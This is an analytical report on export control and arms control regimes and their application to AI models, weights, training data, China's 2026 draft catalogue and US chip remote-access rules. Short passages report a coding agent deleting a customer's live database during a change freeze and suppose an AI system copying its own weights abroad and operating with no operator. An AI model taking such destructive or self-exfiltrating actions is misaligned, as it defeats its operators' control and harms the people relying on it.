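# Arms control and dual-use export controls when the actor is not a state: armed groups, individuals and autonomous AI systems

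## How arms control and export control came to be built around states

Governments limit the spread and use of dangerous weapons through arms control, non-proliferation and export control. Arms control means agreements between states that limit or ban certain weapons or their use, or make them transparent. One example is New START, which capped the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia until it expired in 2026. Another is the accord that grew out of the Bosnian peace settlement, which the European Union still counts as a guarantee of peace in the Western Balkans (*EU Statement on 30th Anniversary of Agreement on Subregional Arms Control*, 2026).

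Non-proliferation aims more narrowly to stop weapons that some states already hold from reaching other states. Its central text is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept international inspection of their nuclear material, and suppliers promise not to send them such material, or equipment for processing it, unless the material is subject to inspection.

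Under export controls, a company must obtain a licence from its own government before it sends certain military or dual-use goods, software or technology abroad. Dual-use items have both civilian and military uses. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, distinguishes export controls from trade sanctions. An export control traditionally applies to every recipient and serves a shared security purpose, while a sanction singles out one state or buyer to change its behaviour. Governments increasingly blur this distinction, as the United States and China have done in their trade disputes.

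### From CoCom to the four regimes

Export control among the Western allies began as an embargo against a rival bloc. In 1949 the United States and its partners formed CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep militarily useful goods from communist countries. Members agreed on three lists, covering munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods, and a secretariat in Paris handled requests for exceptions. CoCom was not based on a treaty, but its consensus rule gave each member a veto over the others' exports of listed goods. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (2006), the United States was the member most likely to use this veto. France, Britain and West Germany often seemed to care more about selling goods than restricting exports.

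CoCom chose its targets by country and changed them as alignments changed. China, for example, faced tougher rules than the Soviet Union until 1972, moved into a category of its own in 1980 and by 1983 counted as a "friendly, nonaligned country" (Ford 2022, *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World*).

Three other groups grew up beside CoCom. India's nuclear test of 1974 had demonstrated that material and know-how sold for peaceful use could end up in a bomb, and seven supplier states responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. UN investigators then found that Iran and Iraq, at war with each other, had obtained ingredients for chemical weapons from several Western states, and Australia convened the group that bears its name. The seven largest industrial democracies followed with the Missile Technology Control Regime. All of these, like the Wassenaar Arrangement that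 later succeeded CoCom, are informal groups of supplier states, as Nonproliferation eLearning's *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual-use export controls*, a training course, explains. (The course dates the nuclear group to 1974; SIPRI and Ford give 1975.)

| Regime | Began | What it covers | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear material, equipment and technology; since 1992 also nuclear-related dual-use items | 48 states |
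| Australia Group | 1985 | Chemicals, biological agents and equipment of use in chemical and biological weapons | 42 states and the EU |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles, drones and related dual-use items | 35 states |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and related dual-use items | 42 states |

CoCom lost its purpose when the Cold War ended. Its 17 members agreed in November 1993 to close it, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, was to include Russia. The United States would not admit Russia while it sold weapons to Iran, and other members would not start without Russia. In June 1995 Russia promised to sign no new arms contracts with Iran, and by the Arrangement's own account it joined the talks that September. Thirty-three founding states agreed on the basic document, the Initial Elements, in July 1996.

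The Wassenaar Arrangement gave up CoCom's strongest power, collective control over individual sales. Under its Initial Elements, each decision to allow or refuse a transfer is "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". A government that refuses a licence for a sensitive dual-use item notifies the other members, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60. Another member may still sell the same item to the same destination, which is known as "undercutting", as long as it reports the sale. Members still decide by consensus what goes on the common lists and into the guidelines.

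The regimes also do not legally bind their members. The WTO describes Wassenaar's decisions as "politically binding", and each government must turn them into national law before they bind any company. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, by contrast, is a legally binding pact on conventional weapons. It had 118 parties in August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU arms export rules face scrutiny as global conflicts sustain illicit trade* (2026). Major arms suppliers have stayed outside that treaty. Although the regimes are informal, their influence extends beyond their members because many non-members copy their lists. Molnár (2026), speaking as head of Wassenaar's secretariat in *General Debate Statement*, called the lists "a public good" and said Wassenaar had 45 partner countries in its outreach talks.

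### One laser, from control list to end-use check

A control list identifies items by technical parameters. For an industrial laser, such as one used to weld car bodies, government experts discuss the list entry in Wassenaar's working groups during the year. The plenary, usually held in December, adopts the new text, and the secretariat publishes it. Each state then writes the change into its own law, as Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* describes. In the European Union, the Commission does this once for all members by replacing an annex to the EU's dual-use regulation. Wassenaar revised its laser entries in 2025. The EU update that included that year's decisions came into force on 20 November 2026, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a notice from the customs software vendor AEB.

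The previous edition of the EU list, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), fills 251 pages. Its ten categories run from nuclear materials to aerospace, and category 6 covers sensors and lasers. A manufacturer with a foreign order first compares the product's measurable performance with the entry, and a laser that meets the entry's parameters needs a licence. "Average output power", for instance, means the laser's total output energy in joules divided by the number of seconds over which it emits a series of pulses.

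General notes at the front of the list apply the controls to used goods as well as new ones. A seller also cannot avoid control by fitting the laser inside an uncontrolled machine, if the laser is the machine's principal element and a buyer could feasibly remove it. The know-how required to build the laser needs a licence too, unless it is already "in the public domain" or is basic scientific research. Software in the public domain is similarly exempt, which matters a good deal for AI models that anyone may download.

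If the laser is on the list, the manufacturer applies to its own country's licensing authority and names the buyer, the destination and the purpose. Officials consider whether the order fits the buyer's business, whether the laser might end up in a weapons programme, and whether another government has already refused a similar sale. They can ask for a signed statement of end use, attach conditions, or refuse the licence. Some governments also send officials after delivery to check whether the item is where the buyer said it would be.

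A careful smuggler will order a laser that falls just below the control threshold. The regimes responded with catch-all controls, which require a licence for an unlisted item when someone suspects a forbidden end use. The authority can warn the exporter and demand a licence, and an exporter who learns of such a use must report it. Governments therefore do not have to list every lower-performance laser, but the controls depend on the quality of the intelligence services that supply the warnings and on the honesty of exporters.

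### Consensus and "Wassenaar minus one"

Under consensus, a single member can block a change to a common list. The rule is reasonable, since governments are more likely to enforce controls they have accepted. But as early as 1999, Russian and Ukrainian delegates reportedly blocked US proposals to ban undercutting and widen reporting.

Members' power to veto changes has become a bigger problem since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia belongs to every regime except the Australia Group, and SIPRI judges that Russia's vetoes on new list items are arguably the most significant problem the regimes face. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that adding a technology to the Wassenaar list can take up to three years even without a veto. The other members cannot expel Russia, because the Wassenaar Arrangement has no procedure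 for expulsion and creating one would need Russia's consent.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's 42 participants, which include both Russia and Ukraine, still agree on some changes to its control lists. In the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (4 December 2025), the Japanese chair reported updated entries for lasers, cameras and imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. Members also dropped certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that they no longer considered militarily significant. The changes the chair listed do not include quantum computers or chipmaking equipment, which members had discussed for years. The next plenary is due in Vienna in December 2026, the Arrangement's thirtieth year.

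Governments that wanted controls on those items bypassed the veto. "Wassenaar minus one" has referred to three plans: expelling Russia, founding a new regime without it, or keeping the Arrangement while like-minded members control the blocked items under their own laws. Expulsion is impossible for the reason just given. A new regime would disrupt the many national laws that rely on the Wassenaar lists, and European governments feared that it would look like a bloc against China. That left the third plan, and during 2024 France, Britain, Canada, the Netherlands, Japan and others tightened national controls on quantum computing, advanced semiconductors or both. That September, the United States created a licence exception for exports to countries with equivalent controls.

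Inside the EU this patchwork opened a hole. Goods move freely between member states, so an exporter could send an item from a country that controls it to one that does not, and ship it abroad from there. A single EU list would close the hole, but the Commission may amend that list only in line with commitments that member states have accepted in the international regimes or by treaty. The draft of the 2025 update, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), carries a memorandum in which officials set out the solution. On 23 May 2025 the member states informed the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items. The Commission treated those promises as commitments of the required kind, although the Arrangement as a whole had never agreed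 to them. (Cyprus, an EU member, is not even among Wassenaar's 42 participants.)

The resulting entries are numbered in a "500 series". According to *EU updates dual-use control list*, a notice from the law firm Hogan Lovells, they are the first on the EU list without agreement in any multilateral regime. Britain introduced similar entries in December 2025. The EU's 2026 update extended the series, and the year's additions included some advanced computing chips and equipment for inspecting the masks used in advanced chipmaking, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

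A Russian veto therefore keeps an item off the common list but does not stop states from controlling it themselves. SIPRI's yearbook chapter *Dual-use and arms trade controls* found that a growing number of states had adopted controls on items first proposed and discussed within Wassenaar, which suggests that the Arrangement is still useful for drafting controls. But coverage is weak, because states that stay out of this parallel effort have not committed to its controls. CSIS counts fewer than 40 countries willing to enforce stringent controls, against nearly 150 with weak oversight. China belongs to only one of the four regimes, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The United States, for decades the leading member of all four, reportedly restricted its officials' travel to Wassenaar meetings in March 2025.

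Specialists disagree about the remedy, but their argument is about which states to trust. Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation, thinks the nuclear, chemical and biological regimes remain sound, because even bitter rivals gain when fewer states hold such weapons. He considers Wassenaar and the missile regime unfit for great-power competition and would supplement them with controls aimed at particular destinations. SIPRI's researchers reply, in effect, that controls aimed at particular states deprive the whole system of its legitimacy and invite retaliation. Ford better explains why Wassenaar stalls, since its founders built it for a period when Russia looked like a partner. But China has recently restricted exports of critical minerals in response to American controls and tariffs, which bears out SIPRI's warning about retaliation.

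The episode also bears on the EU's strategic autonomy, its aim of being able to act in security, technology and trade without depending on decisions made elsewhere. A Russian veto and American pressure can both limit this freedom to act. American pressure led the Dutch government to restrict exports by ASML, which makes advanced chipmaking machines. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* presents the common list partly as a way to keep individual member states from facing such pressure alone.

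### Four assumptions and three cases

The laser's route from list to buyer depends on conditions that held well enough for machine tools and centrifuges. There are four of them.

- A state either holds the dangerous capability or licenses whoever does. The regimes are clubs of supplier governments, and private firms come into them only as applicants for licences.
- A transfer crosses a border, and officials can see it. Customs officers can open a crate, and a licence application describes what is inside.
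- The exporter and the licensing authority can identify the recipient. A statement of end use is worth little if the name on it is false.
- Someone answers for misuse, and the prospect of punishment deters. Courts can fine a company or jail its managers, and other governments can impose sanctions on a state.

None of these held perfectly even for centrifuges. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who headed Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, also ran a smuggling network that dealt with Iran, North Korea and others. Much of its business became public only after centrifuge parts bound for Libya were seized in 2003. States responded by giving themselves more duties, notably in UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004. Boese's *Wassenaar Members Amend Founding Document* reports that Wassenaar's members had first amended the Initial Elements in December 2001, adding a commitment to keep arms and dual-use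 goods from terrorist organisations and individuals. These reforms treat the non-state actor, a person or body not acting under the lawful authority of any state, mainly as a customer whom states must turn away. They offer much less against a private party that already has the capability.

AI challenges the same assumptions, but how much depends on who or what is acting. The simplest case is a non-state actor who uses AI as a tool. In August 2025, for example, the American AI company Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Police can still look for a person with a motive in such a case, but no physical goods crossed a border and no licensing officer saw a buyer's name.

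A company's AI system can also act beyond its instructions. So far this has happened on a small scale. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software firm Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. In such cases the company is easy to find and has strong reasons to cooperate. But nobody chose the act, so punishment can deter only carelessness in building or supervising the system.

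The remaining case is a copy of an AI system that has obtained computing power somewhere and keeps acting with no operator. There seems to be no publicly confirmed example, and the evidence that this could happen comes mostly from laboratory tests. Computer worms are a partial precedent, since some have kept spreading for years after their authors lost control of them, but a worm follows a fixed program, while an AI system could change its methods. An autonomous AI actor is any AI system that carries out a chain of consequential actions that no state, and possibly no person, directed. When such a system has no operator, there is no licence holder to question and nobody to deter with punishment, and the state most closely connected to it may be whichever one happens to host its servers.

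## Control lists and licences applied to AI models

The Wassenaar lists have no entry for general-purpose AI models, and a model has no measurable figure, like a laser's output power, to compare with a number on a list. A developer with a foreign customer therefore has to work out whether the model, or something used to make it, counts as software or technology for another item that is on the lists. A SIPRI analysis of how export controls apply to AI found that the common standards are open to interpretation and that many governments are unsure how to apply them.

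### Software, technology and the two tests

Developers decide what a model is for, gather and prepare training data, choose a learning method, and then run the training, which adjusts the model's weights until its output fits the data. A foreign customer might want the learning algorithm, the dataset, the weights, or a finished program with the weights inside. Each may need a licence as "software" or as "technology", because the dual-use lists control both in connection with the hardware they cover. Wassenaar's separate munitions list covers software in ML21 and technology in ML22.

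A program needs a licence if a control list describes it directly by its technical parameters, or if it was "specially designed or modified" for developing, producing or using a listed item, for example to enable a particular function of that item. Governments differ in how strictly they interpret this phrase, so the same program can need a licence in one country but not in another.

Technology means specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. It includes technical assistance and technical data, such as blueprints, formulae, tables and "models", a word chosen long before language models were being considered. SIPRI concludes that algorithms, training data and trained models could all conceivably qualify. But controls apply only to technology "required" to reach or exceed the performance for which the item is listed. The lists define this narrowly, as the portion of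 the technology "peculiarly responsible" for that performance. For the laser, this would include the recipe for a coating that lifts the output above the threshold, but not a textbook on optics.

Model weights could be classified as either software or technology. A weights file resembles technical data because it holds numbers rather than instructions, but once a program loads those numbers, they determine almost everything the program does. The United States chose technology in January 2025, when it created a control list entry for the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The next administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The classification matters because the exemptions differ. Software on open sale to the public is generally exempt, and so is technology that amounts to basic scientific research, meaning work done mainly to learn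 about fundamental principles rather than for a practical purpose. A company training a model for sale would struggle to claim the research exemption, though a university paper on why neural networks learn would qualify.

The public-domain exemption is the same for both. It covers anything available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and copyright alone does not count as a restriction. Most open-weight models seem to meet this definition, but some have licences that forbid certain uses or users, and a strict official might treat those terms as restrictions.

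It is less clear whether an author needs a licence to publish. The Dutch government thought one was needed in 2012, when the virologist Ron Fouchier wanted to publish experiments that had made bird flu transmissible between ferrets. Officials held that the work was not basic research, because it had a practical aim, and that the manuscript was not yet public. Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence. A court upheld the government's position in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling the question.

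Items that are not on a control list can still fall under catch-all controls. According to SIPRI, the common standard is that these apply when an item is going to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, to missiles for delivering such weapons, or to a military end use in a country under a UN arms embargo. They would not cover a general-purpose AI model sold to a tank manufacturer in a country that is not under an embargo, unless national law went further.

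### Three items put through the tests

A general open-weight model that can read text and images needs no licence. It does not appear on any control list, and its developer did not design it for any listed item. Its usefulness to a weapons engineer does not change that, since it is just as useful to an accountant. Its weights are not peculiarly responsible for the performance of a missile or a radar. Even if an official disagreed on these points, publication would exempt the model. Catch-all controls rarely apply, because a publisher usually does not know who is downloading the model. The position changes if the publisher's engineers help a named missile institute install it, because they are then giving technical assistance to a known user.

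Suppose an arms company fine-tunes the same model, training it further on a smaller set of its own drone images, in which analysts have marked each vehicle by type and side. The resulting model picks out targets for a fire-control system. The munitions list covers target acquisition and recognition equipment specially designed for military use. Because the company has modified software for a listed item and kept the result private, the export needs a licence, even though the base model is public.

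The part of a fine-tuned model that needs the licence may be very small. One common method of fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the changes in a separate file, often less than a hundredth of the original model's size. A recipient who has downloaded the base model needs only that file. If the company ships the unmodified model and the customer does the fine-tuning, nobody has exported modified software.

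The dataset alone is the hardest of the three to classify. It is not a program, so it needs a licence only if it is "required" technology. Raw drone footage probably would not qualify. But developers select, label and structure their data for a purpose, and SIPRI suggests that officials look for that purpose in the dataset. If a listed system recognises tanks only because it was trained on certain labelled images, there is a good argument that those images are required for its performance. Many arms producers also label their own data or commission a proprietary set, which makes the connection to a weapon easier to prove.

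The argument for controlling data weakens as the data become more ordinary. A company might sell labelled aerial photographs of vehicles for traffic studies, and a weapons developer could buy the same photographs. SIPRI accepts that controls cannot cover all such data without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

The existing tests therefore work reasonably well for specialised military products. They do not cover the general model from which a military model is fine-tuned, although the general model probably supplies most of the capability.

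### Exports that no customs officer sees

All three items can leave a country as files. An engineer in Munich who gives a colleague in Singapore the password to a company server may have made an intangible transfer as soon as the colleague opens the folder, with no customs declaration. Size is not much of an obstacle either. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a 2-trillion-parameter model take up two terabytes, which fits on one portable drive or can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in under five hours.

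Authorities have to rely on investigations and audits, sometimes with digital forensics, to find out who opened or copied files. They also rely on exporters to know that their files need a licence, restrict access to them and keep records that an auditor can check. SIPRI notes that some companies and researchers may not realise that they are exporters.

This arrangement suits a large firm with lawyers, access logs and a reputation to protect. It offers little protection against a thief who copies the weights, who will not apply for a licence and may delete the logs. If an AI system copied its own weights to a server abroad, the file would cross the border as in an ordinary export, but no person would have decided to send it. Export law places duties on exporters, so under it an authority could at most ask whether the company had secured the weights properly.

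### The intrusion-software controls of 2013

Wassenaar's members have tried before to write a list entry for dangerous code. Researchers and activists had traced commercial spyware from Western firms to governments that used it against dissidents, and at the December 2013 plenary members agreed on controls connected with "intrusion software". The definition covers software specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections. The software must also either extract or alter data, or change a program's normal execution so that it runs instructions from outside.

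Members controlled the systems and programs that generate, operate or deliver intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the intrusion software itself, so a person who took an infected laptop abroad was not exporting a controlled item.

The technology entry caused most of the trouble. A security researcher who finds a flaw often writes up how to exploit it and sends the details to the manufacturer, which needs them to fix the product and may be in another country. On its face, this was an export of technology for developing intrusion software. The European Union applied the controls from the end of 2014. The US Commerce Department published a draft rule in May 2015 and received more than 200 comments, most of them hostile. That autumn Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan because of the legal burden. The United States dropped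 its draft and returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate, and in December 2017 members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. American rules took effect in 2022.

The drafters took four years to correct a definition in a field where attackers and defenders use the same techniques. They had described what the code does, and eventually had to add the purposes for which people share it. The public-domain exemption also limited the controls from the start. The free, open-source version of Metasploit, a toolkit that security testers use to break into systems, stayed outside the controls, although a paid product with similar functions could need a licence.

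The controls did give governments a hold over spyware companies. Italy withdrew the general export permission of the Milan firm Hacking Team in 2016, so the firm had to seek approval for individual sales outside the EU. But Italy had granted that permission only a year earlier, with the controls already in force. A list entry lets a government refuse a sale, and it remains up to the government to do so. (The EU later wrote its own rules on cyber-surveillance.)

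### China's draft of October 2026

In Announcement No. 48 of 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the national catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The catalogue is separate from China's two dual-use lists, as CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025) explains. One part lists technologies that may not be exported, and a longer part lists those whose export is restricted. The ministries do not need an international regime to agree to the entries, so they can move much faster than Wassenaar.

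The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and would restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. A ministry spokesperson said one reason was that non-state actors or malicious entities might obtain such technology and endanger national and common security (CCTV News (央视新闻), *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). Such a direct reference to non-state actors is unusual for a control list. But like the 2013 technology entry, the entry on vulnerability discovery covers an activity that defenders depend on.

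The magazine journalist Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, set out the technical criteria in the annex. The core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP;
- at least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights;
- capability among the top ten in the world.

The draft would also restrict models that a company trained on China's "important data" and then offered as a service. It would ban exports of models trained on "core data", a more sensitive class in Chinese law.

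The draft uses measures of performance for agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence. An agent that meets any one row of the following table would qualify for restriction.

| Agent technology | Scale | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Planning without human help | Breaks a task into a chain of 20 or more steps | At least 80% accuracy in dividing the task; at least 90% of subtasks succeed |
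| Agents working together | 60 or more at once | At most twice the time a single agent needs; at least 85% consistency |
| Using outside tools | 200 or more tools | At least 90% accuracy in choosing tools; at least 90% success when combining three or more |

A separate restriction covers agents that make fast decisions in changing conditions. It applies only to systems that meet all three criteria: a decision depth of at least 20 steps or at least 10 agents at once; a delay of no more than 200 milliseconds while controlling at least 10 units; and results better than 90% of humans on standard game benchmarks. Rong interprets the restriction as aimed at military uses, but notes that it could also cover the decision engines behind programs that play *StarCraft II*. Agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work would be banned if they perform well enough.

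These figures are much less exact than the watts in a laser entry. An agent that completes 90% of its subtasks on an easy test might complete half on a hard one, so the result depends on who chooses the test. For two laboratories to reach the same answer, an agent entry would have to prescribe a method of measurement, as the laser entry does.

### Online access and the handover of weights

According to the answers in CCTV News, an export takes place when restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. The draft would not treat a foreign customer's use of a restricted model through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets one program send requests to another) as a technology export, because the customer receives only the model's output. Installing the model on servers abroad would count, though the Chinese company could receive an automatic licence if it kept the model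 in its own overseas cloud, where officials see less risk. A June 2026 US order to Anthropic went further by covering access to its models as well as their transfer, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The Chinese line makes sense if the aim is to stop foreign competitors from acquiring the technology. It protects less well against misuse, because a criminal with an account can use much of a model's capability without holding the weights. The provider can at least watch for abuse and close the account, which is impossible once the criminal has a copy of the weights.

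The controls would treat open release differently depending on whether the technology is already public, a distinction that press summaries tend to blur. Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers would fall outside the controls. A company open-sourcing listed technology for the first time would be exporting it, but could use an automatic licence, which the spokesperson described as allowing export almost as soon as the company files. In July 2026 the ministry had discussed a stricter option, limiting foreign downloads of model weights, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*.

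Six days after the announcement, an account affiliated with state television reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and for licensing their models overseas. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews, noted that people around the world were already using DeepSeek's models. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued that Beijing was letting the outflow continue while making clear that it could shut it off. This seems right, because a later government decision could make even an automatic licence harder to get without any change to the list of technologies.

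The public could comment until 15 November 2026. The ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December, so the thresholds remain proposals. However, since 16 October, exporters of the technologies in the draft have had to register before a transfer, giving the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. This duty also covers exports that had begun but were not complete. The ministry applies it to sales of intellectual property, licences for use abroad, and cases where a foreign entity becomes the owner or controller of technology located in China.

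The rule on foreign control closes a route that a Chinese start-up had recently tried. Manus, which makes an AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and Meta announced in December that it would buy the company for more than $2 billion. Chinese agencies began an investigation within two weeks and ordered the parties to cancel the deal in April 2026. Manus announced in August that it would remain independent. Rong credits the case with pushing the new controls forward. It shows how a whole technology can change hands through a company purchase, with no single file that an official could identify as the export.

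### What the thresholds would catch

Training compute can be estimated from two numbers with a standard formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more. The formula is approximate and leaves out the later training in which a model practises tasks, which accounts for a growing share of many developers' total training computation.

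Many large models are made up of sub-networks, only a few of which process any given token, so a model's active parameters can be far fewer than its total parameters. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13), or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The model meets China's size threshold, but its compute is only 6% of the 10^26 FLOP compute threshold. Its developer would need to train it on about 333 trillion tokens to reach that threshold.

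A dense model, which uses every parameter for every token, gives nearly the opposite result. With 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens, the compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is sixteen times as much training as the first model received, yet this model falls below both thresholds. Another 1.7 trillion tokens, about 4% more data, would take it over the compute limit. A developer who wanted to avoid the rule could simply stop early. (Both models are well under or near 10^26, but only the dense one passes 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.)

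The ranking condition could still cover either model, and was presumably written for such gaps. But a model's rank depends on the choice of tests and on how competing models perform. A model could drop out of the top ten, and no longer be subject to the control, because other companies released better ones while its own abilities stayed the same.

The conditions also differ in how easily an official could check them. Anyone with the weights can count the parameters, but the weights do not record how many training tokens the developer used, so an estimate of compute depends on the company's own logs or on what investigators can learn about its data centres.

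A larger problem is that the public-domain exclusion would cover some of the largest Chinese models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the world's largest open-source model at its release, according to Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) in *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026). Rong counts it among three Chinese models above the size threshold, along with Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below the threshold but ranks in the global top ten. The exclusion would cover DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. Of these four models, only ERNIE 5.0, whose weights are closed, would face the full restriction.

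### Whether narrow list entries are worth having

SIPRI suggests new control list entries, at Wassenaar or EU level, for specific sensitive technologies such as facial recognition, rather than controls on general models by size. The parameters in these entries would also help exporters classify the related data and models. SIPRI would like governments to explain how they interpret "required" and "specially designed or modified", and to agree which uses of AI call for special restraint, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons. It also sees a case for wider controls on military end use in high-risk destinations, including where AI models might contribute to grave violations of human rights.

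These proposals would help most with the targeting dataset. Today its owner has to argue from a general definition of technology, and authorities in two countries may reach different answers. A specific control-list entry would settle whether the dataset is controlled, without restricting ordinary photographs or general models. Authorities could also enforce it to a useful degree, because arms producers are identifiable companies that need future licences and government contracts.

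Sceptics can reply that licensing can no longer control the main capability, because model weights have already been published. An armed group can download a strong general model, fine-tune it on images its members have collected, and use the result locally, without any of the specialised products that a narrow control-list entry would cover. If this all happens within one country, there is no export after the download, and no authority can recall the copies. Closed models may also not be far enough ahead of downloadable ones to offer much protection. OODA Loop carried a report that Kimi K3 had beaten Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's flagship, on most benchmarks.

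This objection is convincing for general models that are already public, where a new list entry would achieve almost nothing. It is less convincing for unpublished material. A small group would find it hard to assemble a large collection of labelled military sensor data, and a public base model does not supply one. A licence requirement can keep a company from selling such a collection, or a model fine-tuned on it, to a buyer who could not easily make either.

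The objection also leaves out the company's decision, in each case, to release the weights. The developer of a general model needs no permission to do this under the Wassenaar lists. China's draft would require a filing for listed technology, but approval would be automatic, so it would presumably stop very few releases. To refuse a release, a government would need to judge beforehand how dangerous the particular model is, and neither parameter count nor training compute measures that directly. The government would also be acting alone, and a developer elsewhere could publish a similar model a few months later.

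CSIS estimates that adding an entry to the common Wassenaar list can take up to three years, and most models do not remain current that long. A description of a targeting dataset might still be useful by then, because it concerns a military function. A threshold such as 10^26 FLOP would probably be out of date, as developers learn to get the same performance from less computation. This is a good reason to start with the narrow entries, and to use compute thresholds, if at all, to decide which developers must report to a government.

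## Export controls on AI chips and rented computing power

Chips are the part of AI that governments can control most easily. Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them, but very few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train large models. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, and its most advanced production lines need machines that only ASML of the Netherlands makes. A server with eight of these chips weighs about 130 kilograms, and a few thousand of these servers draw as much electricity as a small town. An inspector can count the chips in a building and compare the number with the invoices.

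US law also applies to most of these chips outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, it covers foreign-made products if the manufacturer relied on certain US technology, software or equipment. In January 2025 the *AI Diffusion Rule* from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that issues export licences, extended this principle to every destination for advanced chips. That extension is still in force. The US government can therefore set conditions on a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and a European company installs in Finland.

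For years, US export controls covered AI chips but hardly restricted their remote use. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in a Malaysian data centre. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

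### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026, with 60 days for public comment. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI because an executive order required federal agencies to do so. The term does not limit the rule to unusually capable systems. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, rather than the bureau itself, according to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

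The rule applies a licence requirement to the chips and does not treat renting as an export. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or hand over advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to certain customers. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Officials decide applications case by case.

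"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H200s. It applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that share resources and balance workloads as one system (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

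If a data centre starts supplying Chinese customers above the threshold after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use, even if it had no part in the original purchase. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days from the effective date to obtain one. The rule also covers chips built into foreign-made machines. Morrison Foerster note that American export law's usual allowance for a small share of US content in a foreign product does not apply here.

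Chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The foreign factories must also presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. The new rule gives them fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the chip's designer comes from a country subject to the licence requirement. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to design its own AI chip and have a factory elsewhere produce it.

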